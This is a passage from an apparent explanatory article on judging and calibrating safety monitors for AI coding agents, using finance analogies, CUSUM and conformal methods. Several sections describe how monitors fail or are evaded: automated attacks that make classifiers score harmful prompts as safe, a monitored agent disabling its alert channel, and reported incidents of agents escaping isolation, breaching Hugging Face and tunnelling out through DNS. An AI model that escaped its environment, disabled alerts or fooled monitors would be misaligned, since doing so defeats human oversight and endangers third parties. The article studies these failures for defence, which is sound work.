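The best share is $m/(gv)$, and the gain over holding only cash is

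$$\frac{m^2}{2gv}$$

Doubling the standard deviation multiplies $v$ by four, so it cuts both the best share and the gain to a quarter. For example, if the forecast excess return is 0.5%, $g$ is 3 and the standard deviation is 4%, the best share to hold in stocks is about 104% of the investor's money, which requires borrowing a little, and the gain is 0.26% a month. If the standard deviation is 8%, the best share falls to 26% and the gain to about 0.07% a month.

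The timing of a predictor's strong forecasts therefore affects its value. Two predictors might each forecast no excess return in nine months out of ten and 1% in the tenth. If both are right on average, they reduce the mean squared error by the same amount. But if the first makes its strong forecasts when the standard deviation is 4% and the second when it is 8%, the first is worth 1.25% a year to this investor and the second only 0.31%.

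Cederburg, Johnson and O'Doherty (2023), in *On the Economic Significance of Stock Return Predictability*, tested how much this matters for 26 published predictors of the US stock market. They modelled a Bayesian investor who learns from past data how returns and predictors move together. The model is a vector autoregression, in which this month's returns and predictors depend on last month's, and the volatility of both can change over time. When estimating how well a predictor works, the investor gives less weight to data from volatile months, because those data are less informative about the underlying relationship. The investor also responds less to a forecast made in a volatile month when deciding how much to invest.

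Cederburg and colleagues found three reasons why a predictor with impressive statistics can be worth little. It may take its extreme values when volatility is high, as in the example above. Its readings may not persist long enough for an investor with a longer horizon to use them. Or it may have fat tails, meaning that very extreme readings are more common than under a bell curve. Several popular predictors had these properties. But allowing for changing volatility produced substantial gains when the investor used only the data available at the time, so volatility is useful information as well as a reason for caution.

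LeCompte's *Usefulness of Published Stock Market Predictors* summarises a 2018 draft of the study, which measured the gains from 25 predictors with hindsight. With constant volatility and a one-month horizon, the gains ranged from 0.03% a year for the ratio of dividends to earnings to 4.37% for the variance risk premium, which is roughly the difference between the variance that option prices imply and the variance that investors should expect. A predictor's statistical strength, measured by its $R^2$, was then a good guide to its value. When the draft allowed volatility to change, the gains fell for 14 predictors and rose for 11, and statistical strength became a much poorer guide. Even with constant volatility, lengthening the horizon to three months cut the gain from the variance risk premium to 1.00%. None of these figures include trading costs.

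Allowing for volatility can also change which predictors look real. Johnson (2019), in *A Fresh Look at Return Predictability Using a More Efficient Estimator*, used a regression that accounts for changing volatility, which made its estimates about 25% more efficient than an ordinary regression's. The dividend yield performed better than before, which suggests that some earlier failures to find an effect were due to noise. The variance risk premium and the president's political party were no longer significant. By contrast, Hollstein, Prokopczuk and colleagues, in *Predicting the Equity Market with Option-Implied Variables*, found that the variance risk premium was a strong predictor both in the data used to fit their models and in later data. The variance risk premium, which looked like the most valuable predictor in the 2018 draft, is therefore also one of the most disputed.

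Knowing how volatile the market is may be worth more than a forecast of its direction. Johannes, Polson and Stroud (2002) simulated investors in the S&P 500 from 1980 to 2000. An investor who adjusted their holdings only for volatility did better than those who tried to predict returns. The predictions performed poorly because expected returns had to be estimated from noisy data. A company might likewise gain more from learning when its monitor is noisy than from slightly improving the monitor's average accuracy.

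### When danger rises with the noise

The comparison with investors supports giving less weight to noisy evidence, both when measuring a monitor's error rates and when acting on an alarm. It doesn't support doing less about danger in volatile conditions, because a company that distrusts an alarm lets the run continue, which may not be safe in the way that holding cash is for an investor who distrusts a forecast.

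The $v$ in the investor's formula is also the variance of the return itself, which the investor would dislike even if they knew the average return exactly. They respond by reducing their exposure to stocks. The company reduces its exposure by pausing more runs.

High volatility often gives an investor two reasons to sell. Guidolin and Na (2007), in *The Economic and Statistical Value of Forecast Combinations under Regime Switching*, cite earlier evidence that average stock returns tend to be lower in volatile periods, so the expected return falls as the risk rises. For the company, a change in conditions can both weaken and strengthen the case for acting on an alarm. Noise makes each alarm weaker evidence, but whatever made the monitor noisy may also have made the agents more dangerous. Robots, for example, fail more often on unfamiliar tasks, where failure detectors can also be less accurate.

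So far, the running example has used a base rate of 0.1% in both conditions. The next table varies the base rate and keeps the altered monitor's error rates fixed. Results are in units per 10,000 runs, compared with never pausing.

| Base rate in altered conditions | Obey every alarm | Pause every run | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −1,003 | −8,000 | Never pause |
| 0.4% | 1,988 | −2,000 | Obey every alarm |
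| 1% | 7,970 | 10,000 | Pause every run |

Obeying the alarms is best when the base rate is between about 0.2% and 0.8%. Above 0.8%, even an unflagged run is dangerous enough to pause. An engineer who saw only that the likelihood ratio had dropped from 40 to 2.5 would want to switch the monitor off, which could be right or a very serious mistake.

The company can choose a policy even if it doesn't know how much the danger has risen. For a fixed policy and fixed error rates, the expected gain rises linearly with the base rate, so only the average of the possible base rates matters. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the base rate is still 0.1% and a 30% chance that it has risen to 1%. The average is 0.37%, and obeying the alarms has an expected gain of about 1,689 units. Obeying is therefore the right policy, even though there is a 70% chance that the base rate is too low for the alarms to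 be worth obeying. With these two possible base rates, obeying the alarms is better than ignoring them if the chance of the higher rate is at least just over 11%.

A monitor can fail when people need it most. *Extreme downside risk and market turbulence* examines how well a measure of the risk of very large losses predicts stock returns. The relationship is highly significant in calm markets but disappears in turbulent ones, when the risk of large losses should matter most. The paper attributes the failure to side effects of persistent volatility and restores a positive relationship by filtering them out of the measure. A company whose monitor fails this way may also have to change what the monitor measures, because moving the threshold would not help.

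### When the size of the loss varies

The loss from a dangerous run can vary too. If the alarm doesn't indicate how large the loss will be, a company that cares about its average result should use the average loss rather than the typical loss, which can be far too low.

Suppose that 98% of dangerous runs cost 200 units and the other 2% cost 20,000, for an average of 596. At the original base rate of 0.1%, acting on the altered monitor's alarms would avert losses of 2,980 units a day at a cost of about 2,003, so the company would gain about 977 a day instead of losing 1,003. But there is a 30% chance that none of its first 60 incidents would be expensive. In that case, an engineer who used them to estimate the average loss would get 200 units and ignore alarms that the company should act on.

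The average loss may also change with the condition. For example, an update that gives agents access to live databases could make mistakes more harmful without making them more common. A company that dislikes uncertainty has a further reason to pause runs when losses vary widely, because a pause replaces a small chance of a very large loss with a known loss.

### Judging a monitor by the steadiness of its gains

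An average can hide long periods of failure. Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, proposes judging economic forecasts in the way investors judge funds, by the risk of their gains as well as the average. He defines the gain from a forecast in period $t$ as the benchmark's loss minus the forecast's loss,

$$r_t=L_t^{\text{benchmark}}-L_t^{\text{forecast}}$$

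and then applies several measures from finance:

- The Sharpe ratio is, as for investments, the average gain divided by its standard deviation.
- The Sortino ratio divides the average gain by a measure of the periods in which the forecast did worse than the benchmark, $\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\min(r_t,0)^2}$, where $T$ is the number of periods.
- The Omega ratio is the total of the positive gains divided by the total of the negative ones, ignoring their sign.
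- The maximum drawdown is the largest fall in the cumulative gain from an earlier peak.

The Sharpe ratio is closely related to the Diebold–Mariano test, the standard way to check whether one forecast has a lower average loss than another. If gains in different periods are unrelated, the test statistic is $\sqrt{T}$ times the Sharpe ratio, where $T$ is the number of periods, so only the test statistic grows with $T$.

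For the coding agents, $r_t$ can be the daily gain from obeying every alarm rather than never pausing. Ignoring daily luck, this gain is 1,392 units on an ordinary day and −1,003 on an altered one. If a fifth of days are altered, the average is 913, the Sharpe ratio is about 0.95, the Sortino ratio is about 2.0 and the Omega ratio is about 5.6. The maximum drawdown depends on the order of the days, and is about 1,000 units if altered days never occur consecutively but about 30,000 if 30 of them come in a row.

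Goulet Coulombe applied these measures to forecasts of the US economy, comparing each model with a simple benchmark that predicts a variable from its own past values. For unemployment a year ahead, between 2007 and 2019, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) had 20% less squared error than the benchmark, and a neural network had 18% less. But the random forest had a Sortino ratio of 4.8 and the neural network only 0.5, because the network sometimes did much worse than the benchmark.

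Professional forecasters also did well by these measures. In forecasts of economic growth one quarter ahead, a neural network had a larger average gain than the median of a survey of professionals, but the survey had the better Sortino ratio, 1.80 against 1.09. Kernel ridge regression beat both, with the highest average gain and a Sortino ratio of 2.85, so accuracy and steadiness didn't always conflict. In a competition covering 48,000 monthly data series, allowing for risk barely changed the rankings. Goulet Coulombe treats some of his contrasts for the period after 2020 as suggestive, because they come from only 13 to 17 quarters.

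These ratios can mislead when applied to safety monitors. If the benchmark is a policy of never pausing, a missed dangerous run does the same harm under both policies, so only unnecessary pauses are recorded as losses for the monitor. A monitor that misses a catastrophe could therefore have an excellent Sortino ratio. Comparing the monitor with a policy of pausing every run would record missed dangers as losses.

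The ratios also don't measure the size of the gain. A monitor that gained 10 units every day would have no bad days and an infinite Sortino ratio, but it would be worth far less than one that averages 913. A company that can withstand the losses on bad days should prefer the higher average. Drawdowns matter more if a long run of losses would use up the company's review budget or cause some other harm that the daily figures don't include.

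Combining several forecasts also reduces the risk of failure. Some models adapt quickly when conditions change and others are more reliable when conditions are stable, so averaging them is a hedge against not knowing when the next change will come. Guidolin and Na report that, for portfolios of US assets between 1985 and 2004, combining forecasts could raise the Sharpe ratio from 0.20 to 0.36. The best combinations used equal weights or weights based on each model's past performance. Methods that estimated more complicated weights did worse because of errors in the estimates. Combining monitors could help in the same way, provided that a single change doesn't make them all fail.

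### When nobody knows how reliable a signal is

Everything so far assumes that the company can put probabilities on how noisy its monitor is. After an unfamiliar change, it might know only a range for the noise. *Ambiguity, Information Quality, and Asset Pricing* (Epstein and Schneider, 2008) models investors in this position who dislike not knowing the odds. They judge each action by its worst plausible outcome, so they treat bad news as if it were very reliable and good news as if it were unreliable.

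In an earlier version of the paper, Epstein and Schneider (2004) illustrate the idea with two urns. Each contains a "coin ball", whose colour depends on a fair coin toss, and equal numbers of black and white balls. The first urn has four of these other balls. The second has either two or six, and nobody knows which. You draw one ball from each urn, and both are black. If an urn has $n$ other balls, the probability that its coin ball is black is now

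$$\frac{n/2+1}{n+1}$$

That is 3/5 for the first urn, and either 2/3 or 4/7 for the second. Epstein and Schneider think it is natural to prefer the first urn whether you are betting that the coin ball is black or that it is white. No single probability can justify both preferences, because you would prefer the second urn for a bet on white if you thought the chance that it has two other balls was below 30%, and for a bet on black if you thought the chance was above 30%. The urns are a thought experiment, so they don't show how many people have these preferences.

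The 2004 version uses the model to explain the US stock market after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Prices dropped when the market reopened on 17 September and kept falling over the following week before gradually recovering. Investors suddenly had to interpret news about terrorism and foreign policy, which they had little experience doing. If they treated each piece of bad news as highly reliable, prices could keep falling even without an extreme run of bad news.

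For the company, suppose $s$ could be anywhere between 1 and 2. The chance that a run scoring 3 is dangerous is then between 0.27% and 5.2%. The expected loss from letting it continue is between 0.5 and 10.4 units, and the loss from pausing it is 1 unit. If the company judged each action by its worst case, it would pause the run. For a run with a reassuring score of −1, the likelihood ratio would be between 0.02 and 0.37, and the company would use 0.37.

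This is a poor rule for a company to adopt, though it may describe investors correctly, because knowing less about a monitor can make the company respond more strongly to its alarms. If $s$ is between 1 and 2, a score of 1.5 has a ratio of at most 2.7, so the company would let the run continue. If the engineers then admitted that $s$ might be as low as 0.5, the highest possible ratio would jump to 55 and the company would have to pause the run, because the rule ignores how unlikely the lowest value of $s$ is.

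Minimax regret is a less extreme rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1951. An action's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best action for the true state of the world. The rule is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose conditions have changed and the base rate is either 0.1% or 1%, but the company has no idea which is more likely. These are the regrets per 10,000 runs.

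| Policy | Regret if the base rate is 0.1% | Regret if the base rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 0 | 10,000 |
| Obey every alarm | 1,003 | 2,030 |
| Pause every run | 8,000 | 0 |

Obeying every alarm is the best policy by minimax regret, because its regret is never more than 2,030 units. Pausing every run would be best if we judged each policy by its worst total loss, which is 10,000 units for that policy (at either base rate), about 12,030 for obeying every alarm and 20,000 for never pausing.

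The problem with minimax regret is that adding an option can change the decision even if the rule rejects that option. Suppose an outside firm offers to inspect every run and stop all the dangerous ones, charging 2,000 units on a day with at least 50 dangerous runs and 22,000 on any other day. Compared with never pausing, the offer gains 18,000 units if the base rate is 1% and loses 20,000 if it is 0.1%. The largest regret from obeying alarms is now 10,030 units, because the offer does that much better at the 1% base rate. The largest regret from pausing every run is still 8,000, and the largest from accepting the offer is 20,000. The rule therefore rejects the offer but switches from obeying alarms to pausing every run.

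A similar problem affects another of Goulet Coulombe's measures, the Edge Ratio, which compares a forecast in each period with the best of its rivals in hindsight. He connects the measure to minimax regret. He warns that adding an erratic but distinctive rival can change how the other forecasts rank, so he recommends comparing Edge Ratios only within a fixed set of forecasts.

The company can avoid both problems by estimating a probability, and a rough estimate may be enough. Suppose the base rate is either 0.1% or 1%. If the chance that it is 1% lies between about 11% and 78%, obeying every alarm has the best expected result of the three original policies. The firm's offer doesn't change how those three policies compare. Engineers who can't agree on an exact probability might still agree that it falls within that range.

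## Working out which condition holds now

A company that knows its monitor's error rates in each condition still has to work out which condition holds now. Sometimes it can look this up, for example from the agent's version number. When it can't, it can use the alarms as evidence.

The monitor in the running example flags about 2.1% of all runs in ordinary conditions and 20% in altered ones, so an alarm is about 9.6 times as likely in altered conditions. If the company put the chance of altered conditions at 20% before the alarm, it should now put it at 71%.

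It should still pause the run. The run has a 3.85% chance of being dangerous if conditions are ordinary and a 0.25% chance if they are altered. There is a 29% chance that conditions are ordinary and a 71% chance that they are altered, so the weighted average is 1.3%, well above the 0.5% threshold.

Acting on alarms is worthwhile until the chance of altered conditions passes 58%. Beyond that, the expected loss of 1,003 units a day in altered conditions outweighs the expected gain of 1,392 in ordinary ones, once each is weighted by its probability. This limit applies to the company's belief before an alarm, and the equivalent limit after an alarm is 93%. An engineer who compared the 71%, which already takes the alarm into account, with the 58% limit would count the alarm twice and wrongly let the run continue.

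Several runs provide much stronger evidence than one. If the monitor flags $k$ of the last $n$ runs, then

$$\text{odds of altered conditions}=\text{prior odds}\times\left(\frac{0.2003}{0.0208}\right)^{k}\times\left(\frac{0.7997}{0.9792}\right)^{n-k}$$

Each alarm multiplies the odds by about 9.6, and each unflagged run reduces them by about 18%. The table starts from a 20% prior.

| Alarms in the last 100 runs | Chance that conditions are altered | Chance that a flagged run is dangerous | Pause flagged runs? |
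|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 0.001% | 3.9% | Yes |
| 8 | 13% | 3.4% | Yes |
| 9 | 64% | 1.5% | Yes |
| 10 | 95% | 0.41% | No |
| 11 | 99.6% | 0.26% | No |

At 10,000 runs a day, 100 runs take about a quarter of an hour. But the calculation assumes that conditions stayed the same during those runs and that the runs were independent. Ten alarms from one customer repeating the same task may provide little more evidence than a single alarm, and one alarm in 100 runs would suggest ordinary conditions.

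The calculation also considers only the two conditions on the company's list. If the monitor flagged 60 runs out of 100, the calculation would give a probability near 1 that conditions were altered, even though that count is about ten standard deviations above the count expected under altered conditions. It would be more sensible to conclude that something new had happened.

### Witnesses of unknown reliability

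The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann analysed a similar problem in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their basic model, a witness is either fully reliable or a randomiser who makes the report with probability $a$ whether or not it is true. If the claim has prior probability $h$ and the witness has probability $\rho$ of being reliable, then after the report the probability that the witness is reliable is

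$$\frac{h\rho}{h\rho+a(1-\rho)}$$

This is higher than $\rho$ only if $h$ is greater than $a$. So a witness who reports something improbable loses credibility, unless a randomiser would have been even less likely to report it.

Suppose the claim is that a run is dangerous, with $h$ at 0.1%, $\rho$ at 80% and $a$ at 20%. A single report cuts the chance that the witness is reliable from 80% to 2%, but the report still matters because it raises the chance of danger from 0.1% to about 2%.

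If a second, independent witness with the same characteristics agrees, the chance that the first is reliable recovers to 29%, and the chance of danger rises to 31%. The company's monitor loses less credibility from one alarm than Bovens and Hartmann's witness does, because it sometimes flags harmless runs even in ordinary conditions. A reviewer can restore that credibility by finding that the first flagged run was dangerous, which lowers the chance of altered conditions from 71% to about 14%, below where it started.

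### What alarm counts cannot tell

These calculations assume that only the monitor's error rates change between conditions. But as with the hospitals' sepsis alerts, a rise in alarms could also mean that danger has become more common. The altered monitor raises alarms on 20% of runs when 1 run in 1,000 is dangerous, and the ordinary monitor would raise just as many if 23% of runs were dangerous.

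If the monitor has degraded, the company should ignore the alarms. But if 23% of runs are dangerous, it should pause every run, because even an unflagged run has about a 6% chance of being dangerous.

Reviewing a few alarms separates these two explanations, because 92% of alarms are real if the monitor is sound and only 0.25% are if it has degraded. A harmless flagged run is about 13 times as probable if the monitor has degraded, so two of them raise the odds of degradation nearly 170-fold. One dangerous flagged run lowers those odds about 370-fold. Two or three reviews cost 2 or 3 units, while wrongly ignoring a sound monitor could cost the company hundreds of thousands in a day.

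Intermediate cases are harder. If the monitor had degraded and the base rate had also risen to 1%, the alarm rate would still be about 20%, and about 2.5% of alarms would be real. Based on the previous section's figures, the company should then pause every run. Reviewers would have to check about 120 alarms to have a 95% chance of finding a real one. The monitor would produce that many in less than two hours, but a company that stopped after three harmless ones would probably reach the wrong conclusion.

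### Missed dangers take longer to find

Reviewers see a false alarm as soon as they open the flagged run, but they see a missed danger only if it causes visible harm or someone examines a run the monitor passed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take long observation to detect.

In ordinary conditions, the monitor misses 2 dangerous runs a day among about 9,790 unflagged ones. If the company audits a random 5% of unflagged runs, it finds a miss about once every ten days. In altered conditions the monitor misses 5 a day, and the audit finds one about every four days.

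The audit takes a long time to tell these two rates apart. If conditions are altered, it needs about 38 days on average to favour that explanation by 20 to 1. At 1 unit per run, it also costs about 490 units a day in ordinary conditions, more than a third of what the monitor gains.

The company could find misses faster by concentrating its audit on runs that scored just below the alarm threshold. If half of the missed runs are in the top-scoring tenth of unflagged runs, and the company spends half its audit there, it would find a miss about every 3.6 days in ordinary conditions, for the same money. It should still sample the rest at random, because dangers that the monitor doesn't detect at all will have low scores. Staging dangerous runs would be even faster. About 13 would be enough, on average, to favour a 50% detection rate over an 80% one by 20 to 1, but only for the kinds of danger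 that the company thought to stage.

Disagreement between monitors can also reveal harmful prompts that one of them missed. Leong (2026) tested 49 harmful prompts in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, each altered by an automated attack until one classifier scored it as safe. A second classifier, Llama Guard, gave a conflicting score on 37 of them. This works less well against an attacker who knows about the second classifier. In another experiment, an attacker with full access to two related classifiers got safe scores from both on 11 of 20 prompts.

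Some monitors are quiet because they aren't working. A reasoning model writes out hidden reasoning before it answers, so a tight length limit can cut it off before it gives a score. If the software turns the empty reply into a default score, the operator won't see the failure. Leong found that three reasoning models gave no valid scores in 100 attempts when limited to 16 tokens (fragments of words). For one of them, OpenAI's o3, half of the replies to harmless prompts were valid at a limit of 46 tokens, but attack prompts needed a limit of 117 to reach the same rate. The cause of the gap is unclear because the attack prompts also differed in length and wording. Still, an operator who tested the limit only on harmless prompts could easily set it too low. A monitor can also be quiet because someone, or the monitored agent itself, has disabled the channel that carries its alerts.

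### Detecting a change with CUSUM

So far, the company has judged a fixed batch of runs. In practice, it watches a continuous stream and wants to detect changes in conditions quickly. If it reacts to every small cluster of alarms, it will often be wrong, but while it waits for more evidence, it will be acting on bad alarms.

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a standard method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, in 1954. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a change:

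1. Start the total at zero.
2. After each run, add the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between altered and ordinary conditions. For this monitor, that means adding 2.27 for a flagged run and subtracting 0.20 for an unflagged one.
3. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
4. If the total passes a barrier $h$, report a change.

In symbols, if $x_t$ is the monitor's output on run $t$,

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{P(x_t\mid\text{altered})}{P(x_t\mid\text{ordinary})}\right)$$

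Suppose the barrier is 12.6. In ordinary conditions, an isolated alarm raises the total to 2.27, and 12 unflagged runs bring it back to zero. If conditions then change and the monitor flags every fifth run, each group of five runs adds about 1.46. The total passes the barrier at the ninth alarm, 40 runs after the first alarm.

The reset keeps the total from falling far below zero during a long quiet period. Without it, a day of ordinary runs would bring the total to about −1,500, and after a change the total would take another 5,200 runs, or half a day, to get back to zero.

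A higher barrier means fewer false alerts and a longer delay. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that the average time to a false alert is at least $e^h$ runs. The delay grows only in proportion to $h$, so making false alerts much rarer adds little delay.

| Barrier $h$ | Average time to a false alert | Average delay after a change |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2 | at least 10,000 runs (a day) | about 32 runs (5 minutes) |
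| 12.6 | at least 300,000 runs (a month) | about 43 runs (6 minutes) |
| 15.1 | at least 3.65 million runs (a year) | about 52 runs (7 or 8 minutes) |

The best place for the barrier depends on how much the company loses from late alerts and from false ones. Moving it from 9.2 to 12.6 adds 11 runs of delay, which loses the company about 1 unit each time conditions change. If each false alert made the company ignore its alarms for an hour while it investigated, it would lose about 58 units, so the higher barrier is clearly better.

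Detection is this fast only because the alarm rate rises nearly tenfold. If it rose from 2.1% to 3%, a CUSUM designed for that change and allowed one false alert a month would take about 15 hours to detect it. The company could accept that delay, because such a small rise in false alarms wouldn't make the alarms unprofitable.

A loss of detection is far more serious, but it barely changes the alarm count. If the monitor loses all ability to detect danger but still flags 2% of harmless runs, the alarm rate falls only from 2.08% to 2.00%. Even a CUSUM designed for this change would take more than two months to detect it. That assumes a perfectly steady false-alarm rate, which is unrealistic, and a drift of a tenth of a percentage point would hide the change. A CUSUM applied to the misses found in a 5% audit would detect it in about eight days, with the same allowance for false alerts.

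### Tests of drift detectors

Leong tested how quickly a different kind of detector detects changes in the scores of four safety classifiers. The detector compares the last 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. The KS statistic is the largest gap, at any score, between the share of recent scores below that score and the share of reference scores below it. Unlike the company's CUSUM, this detector doesn't require a description of the altered condition in advance.

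Across 800 combinations of classifier, type of shift, window length and random seed, the detector correctly reported 86.8% of shifts. A report counted as correct only if the detector also raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts.

But the reference prompts were harmless and the shifted ones were mostly harmful, so the detector was responding at least partly to an increase in harmful prompts. The results don't show whether it would also detect a classifier becoming less accurate. An operator who received such an alert couldn't tell which of the two had happened, just as the company couldn't tell from its 20% alarm rate.

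False alerts also became 5.4 times as frequent on mixed traffic like a real service's, unless Leong recalibrated the detector on representative traffic. A detector calibrated on one kind of traffic can flag ordinary variety as a change.

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured false alerts by simulating 30 days of monitoring on a standard dataset about people's incomes. He drew each day's batch from the same data as the reference set, so every alert was false. The table shows the average number of days with an alert for three of the five detectors he tested.

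| Cases per day | Population stability index | KS test | Adversarial detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The population stability index, which is common in credit scoring, divides cases into bins and measures how far the share in each bin has moved. With ten equal bins and no drift, chance alone produces an index of about $9/n$ for a batch of $n$ cases. That is 0.18 for 50 cases, just below the conventional alert level of 0.2, and 0.045 for 200 cases. An alert at 0.2 is therefore weaker evidence of drift in a small batch than in a large one.

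The adversarial detector trains a classifier to tell new cases from old ones and reports a change if the classifier succeeds. It gave few false alerts on larger batches but detected at most 46% of days with drift. A detector based on maximum mean discrepancy almost never gave a false alert, but it also missed almost all real drift. The KS test did best overall, detecting up to 90% of drift days when the drift was large.

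Singh's tables contradict his further claim that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of features tested, substantially reduced false alerts. For all three detectors he corrected, the counts are identical with and without the correction at every batch size. The uncorrected KS counts are also suspiciously low, since even one test a day at the 5% level should give about 1.5 false alerts in 30 days. Perhaps the software was already applying a correction, or the test was unusually conservative on this data. Either way, the study is good evidence about the population stability index but not about the correction.

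Detectors can also miss whole categories of change. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for instance to route a customer's message. When some options became the right answer more or less often than before, detectors based on the model's confidence or its internal representation of the input missed the change. A simple test detected 95% to 99% of these shifts by comparing how often the model had chosen each option in its last 50 decisions with the usual frequencies. Their system also ran a CUSUM and a KS test, with alert levels set by simulation so that at most 5% of unshifted streams would trigger a false alert.

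### What conformal calibration guarantees

Instead of waiting for a detector to report that a threshold has gone wrong, a company could try to choose one that comes with a guarantee. Conformal calibration does this using past cases. Schirmer and colleagues use a version called conformal risk control. Suppose the company has $n$ harmless runs and will accept a false-alarm rate of $\epsilon$. It picks the most sensitive threshold for which

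$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\epsilon$$

where $k$ is the number of those runs that the threshold flags. With 99 harmless runs and a 5% target, the threshold can flag at most four.

If the next harmless run comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five and triggering an alarm. This holds even if the scores don't follow a bell curve or the monitor is poor, as long as the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

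The guarantee holds on average over the sets of 99 runs that the company might have drawn. With any particular set, there is about a 44% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 5%. Schirmer and colleagues also use a stricter version that keeps the rate below the target with a chosen level of confidence. For 90% confidence, the threshold could flag at most one of the 99 runs, so the monitor would catch fewer dangerous runs.

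A guaranteed false-alarm rate does not show how many unsafe responses a monitor will catch. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests on two collections of harmful AI responses, the monitors stayed within their false-alarm targets on both, but they caught nearly all the unsafe responses in one and fewer than 80% in the other, where the underlying classifier was less suited to the task. The guarantee also does not apply within each condition. A threshold with an average false-alarm rate of 5.6% could, like the company's monitor, flag 2% of harmless runs in ordinary conditions and 20% in altered ones.

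The guarantee breaks when new runs stop resembling the calibration runs, for example after an update to the agent. One repair is to give more weight to the old cases that look most like current ones. This requires an estimate of how much more common each kind of case has become, usually from a classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones. Leong found that this repair failed without warning for three of four safety classifiers. Their internal representations had so many dimensions that the old-versus-new classifier could separate the two groups perfectly. It therefore scored every old case as unlike the new ones and gave them all the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to no reweighting.

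Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions made the method's set of possible answers include the right one more often on prompts from a later period, by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. Leong didn't repeat the measurement for other kinds of shift. Reweighting also can't help if the same input now means something different, because then no old case has the right label.

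Saeed and colleagues tested thresholds under shift but claimed no guarantee for unfamiliar conditions. Their system answers only when its estimated risk is low enough, and aims to be wrong on at most 10% of the questions it answers. They set the threshold using familiar data and two kinds of shifted data, none of which appeared in the shifted tests. The error rate exceeded 10% in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, depending on the model. A method valid with 90% confidence would fail about 2.7 tests on average, so this is a good result. Conformal prediction sets exceeded the limit in 9 to 14 tests, but they have a different guarantee, that the set of possible answers usually contains the right one.

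After a drift alert, their system switches to its strictest threshold and answers fewer questions. A decision model can decline to answer, but a safety monitor has no such neutral option, because lowering its alarm threshold causes more pauses and raising it causes more misses.

The system can also retrain itself on labelled cases from a new condition. It accepts an update only if the new version does significantly better on new cases it hasn't trained on and loses no more than 5 points of accuracy on old ones. This method beat every rival on a small language model, but scored 0.4 to 1.4 points below them on a larger one because it was too strict about accepting updates. Most of the benefit came from training on old and new cases together, and the acceptance test mainly prevented useless updates.

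The company might prefer to avoid labels by resetting its threshold every day to flag 2% of the latest runs. That works if the monitor has become noisier. But if 23% of runs have become dangerous, the monitor would flag fewer than a tenth of them after the reset, and the alarm count would look normal. Someone should review a sample of alarms before each reset.

### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI uses several of these checks on its own AI agents. In March 2026, its monitoring of internal coding agents covered about 99.9% of traffic, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, and only interactions that looked problematic reached a human. That limits how much of their colleagues' work people have to read. But even with that coverage, a monitor can miss half the dangerous runs in the traffic it checks.

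The company has since expanded the system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, sets out four automated layers followed by a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* describes the first three:

- Layer 0 uses activation probes, set to catch as much as possible even at the cost of false alarms.
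- Layer 1 is an AI reviewer that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
- Layer 2 is an investigative agent that can read the full history and run code to check evidence. One version looks for security incidents and another for behaviour worth studying.

According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, in sensitive work, layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs and other records to determine whether to alert a person. Each layer examines the previous layer's alarms, so the resource-intensive checks run on only a small share of activity.

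OpenAI also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag, because it is still assessing whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. This works like the company's audit and has the same limits. If the probes missed one incident a week, the sample would include about one every 20 weeks. The sample also goes to an AI reviewer, so it reveals only the misses the reviewer can recognise. Internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and training runs for its most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, so this sample doesn't measure what the reviewer misses there. OpenAI lists separate audits of internal traffic, simulated attacks and red-teaming, in which people or AI systems deliberately try to defeat the monitors.

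OpenAI tested the system on a real incident. In July 2026, its agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running during that evaluation. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through the expanded system, the monitors alerted its security team at the point in the recording about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face.

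OpenAI ran this test itself, and Diario TI notes that the company has published no independent validation. The engineers had expanded the monitoring in response to this incident, so they knew what they were looking for. One success is weak evidence, because a system that detected only half of such incidents would pass the test half the time. The replay also doesn't measure false alarms, so a system that alerted staff every half hour would have passed too.

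A live case in September is better evidence of speed. During training, a model used DNS queries, which normally look up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But OpenAI can report detection times only for escapes it has found, so this case can't show how many others the monitors missed.

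## Testing the monitor together with the response it triggers

The company gains 1,392 units on an ordinary day only if the pause always comes in time to avert the loss and pausing a harmless run loses nothing beyond the 1 unit for a review. If only one alarm in ten came before the damage was done, the company would lose about 48 units a day by acting on the alarms. If every alarm came in time but each needless pause also spoiled about 7 units' worth of work, the gain would disappear. The monitor's error rates would be the same in all these cases, so the company could not distinguish them by testing the monitor alone.

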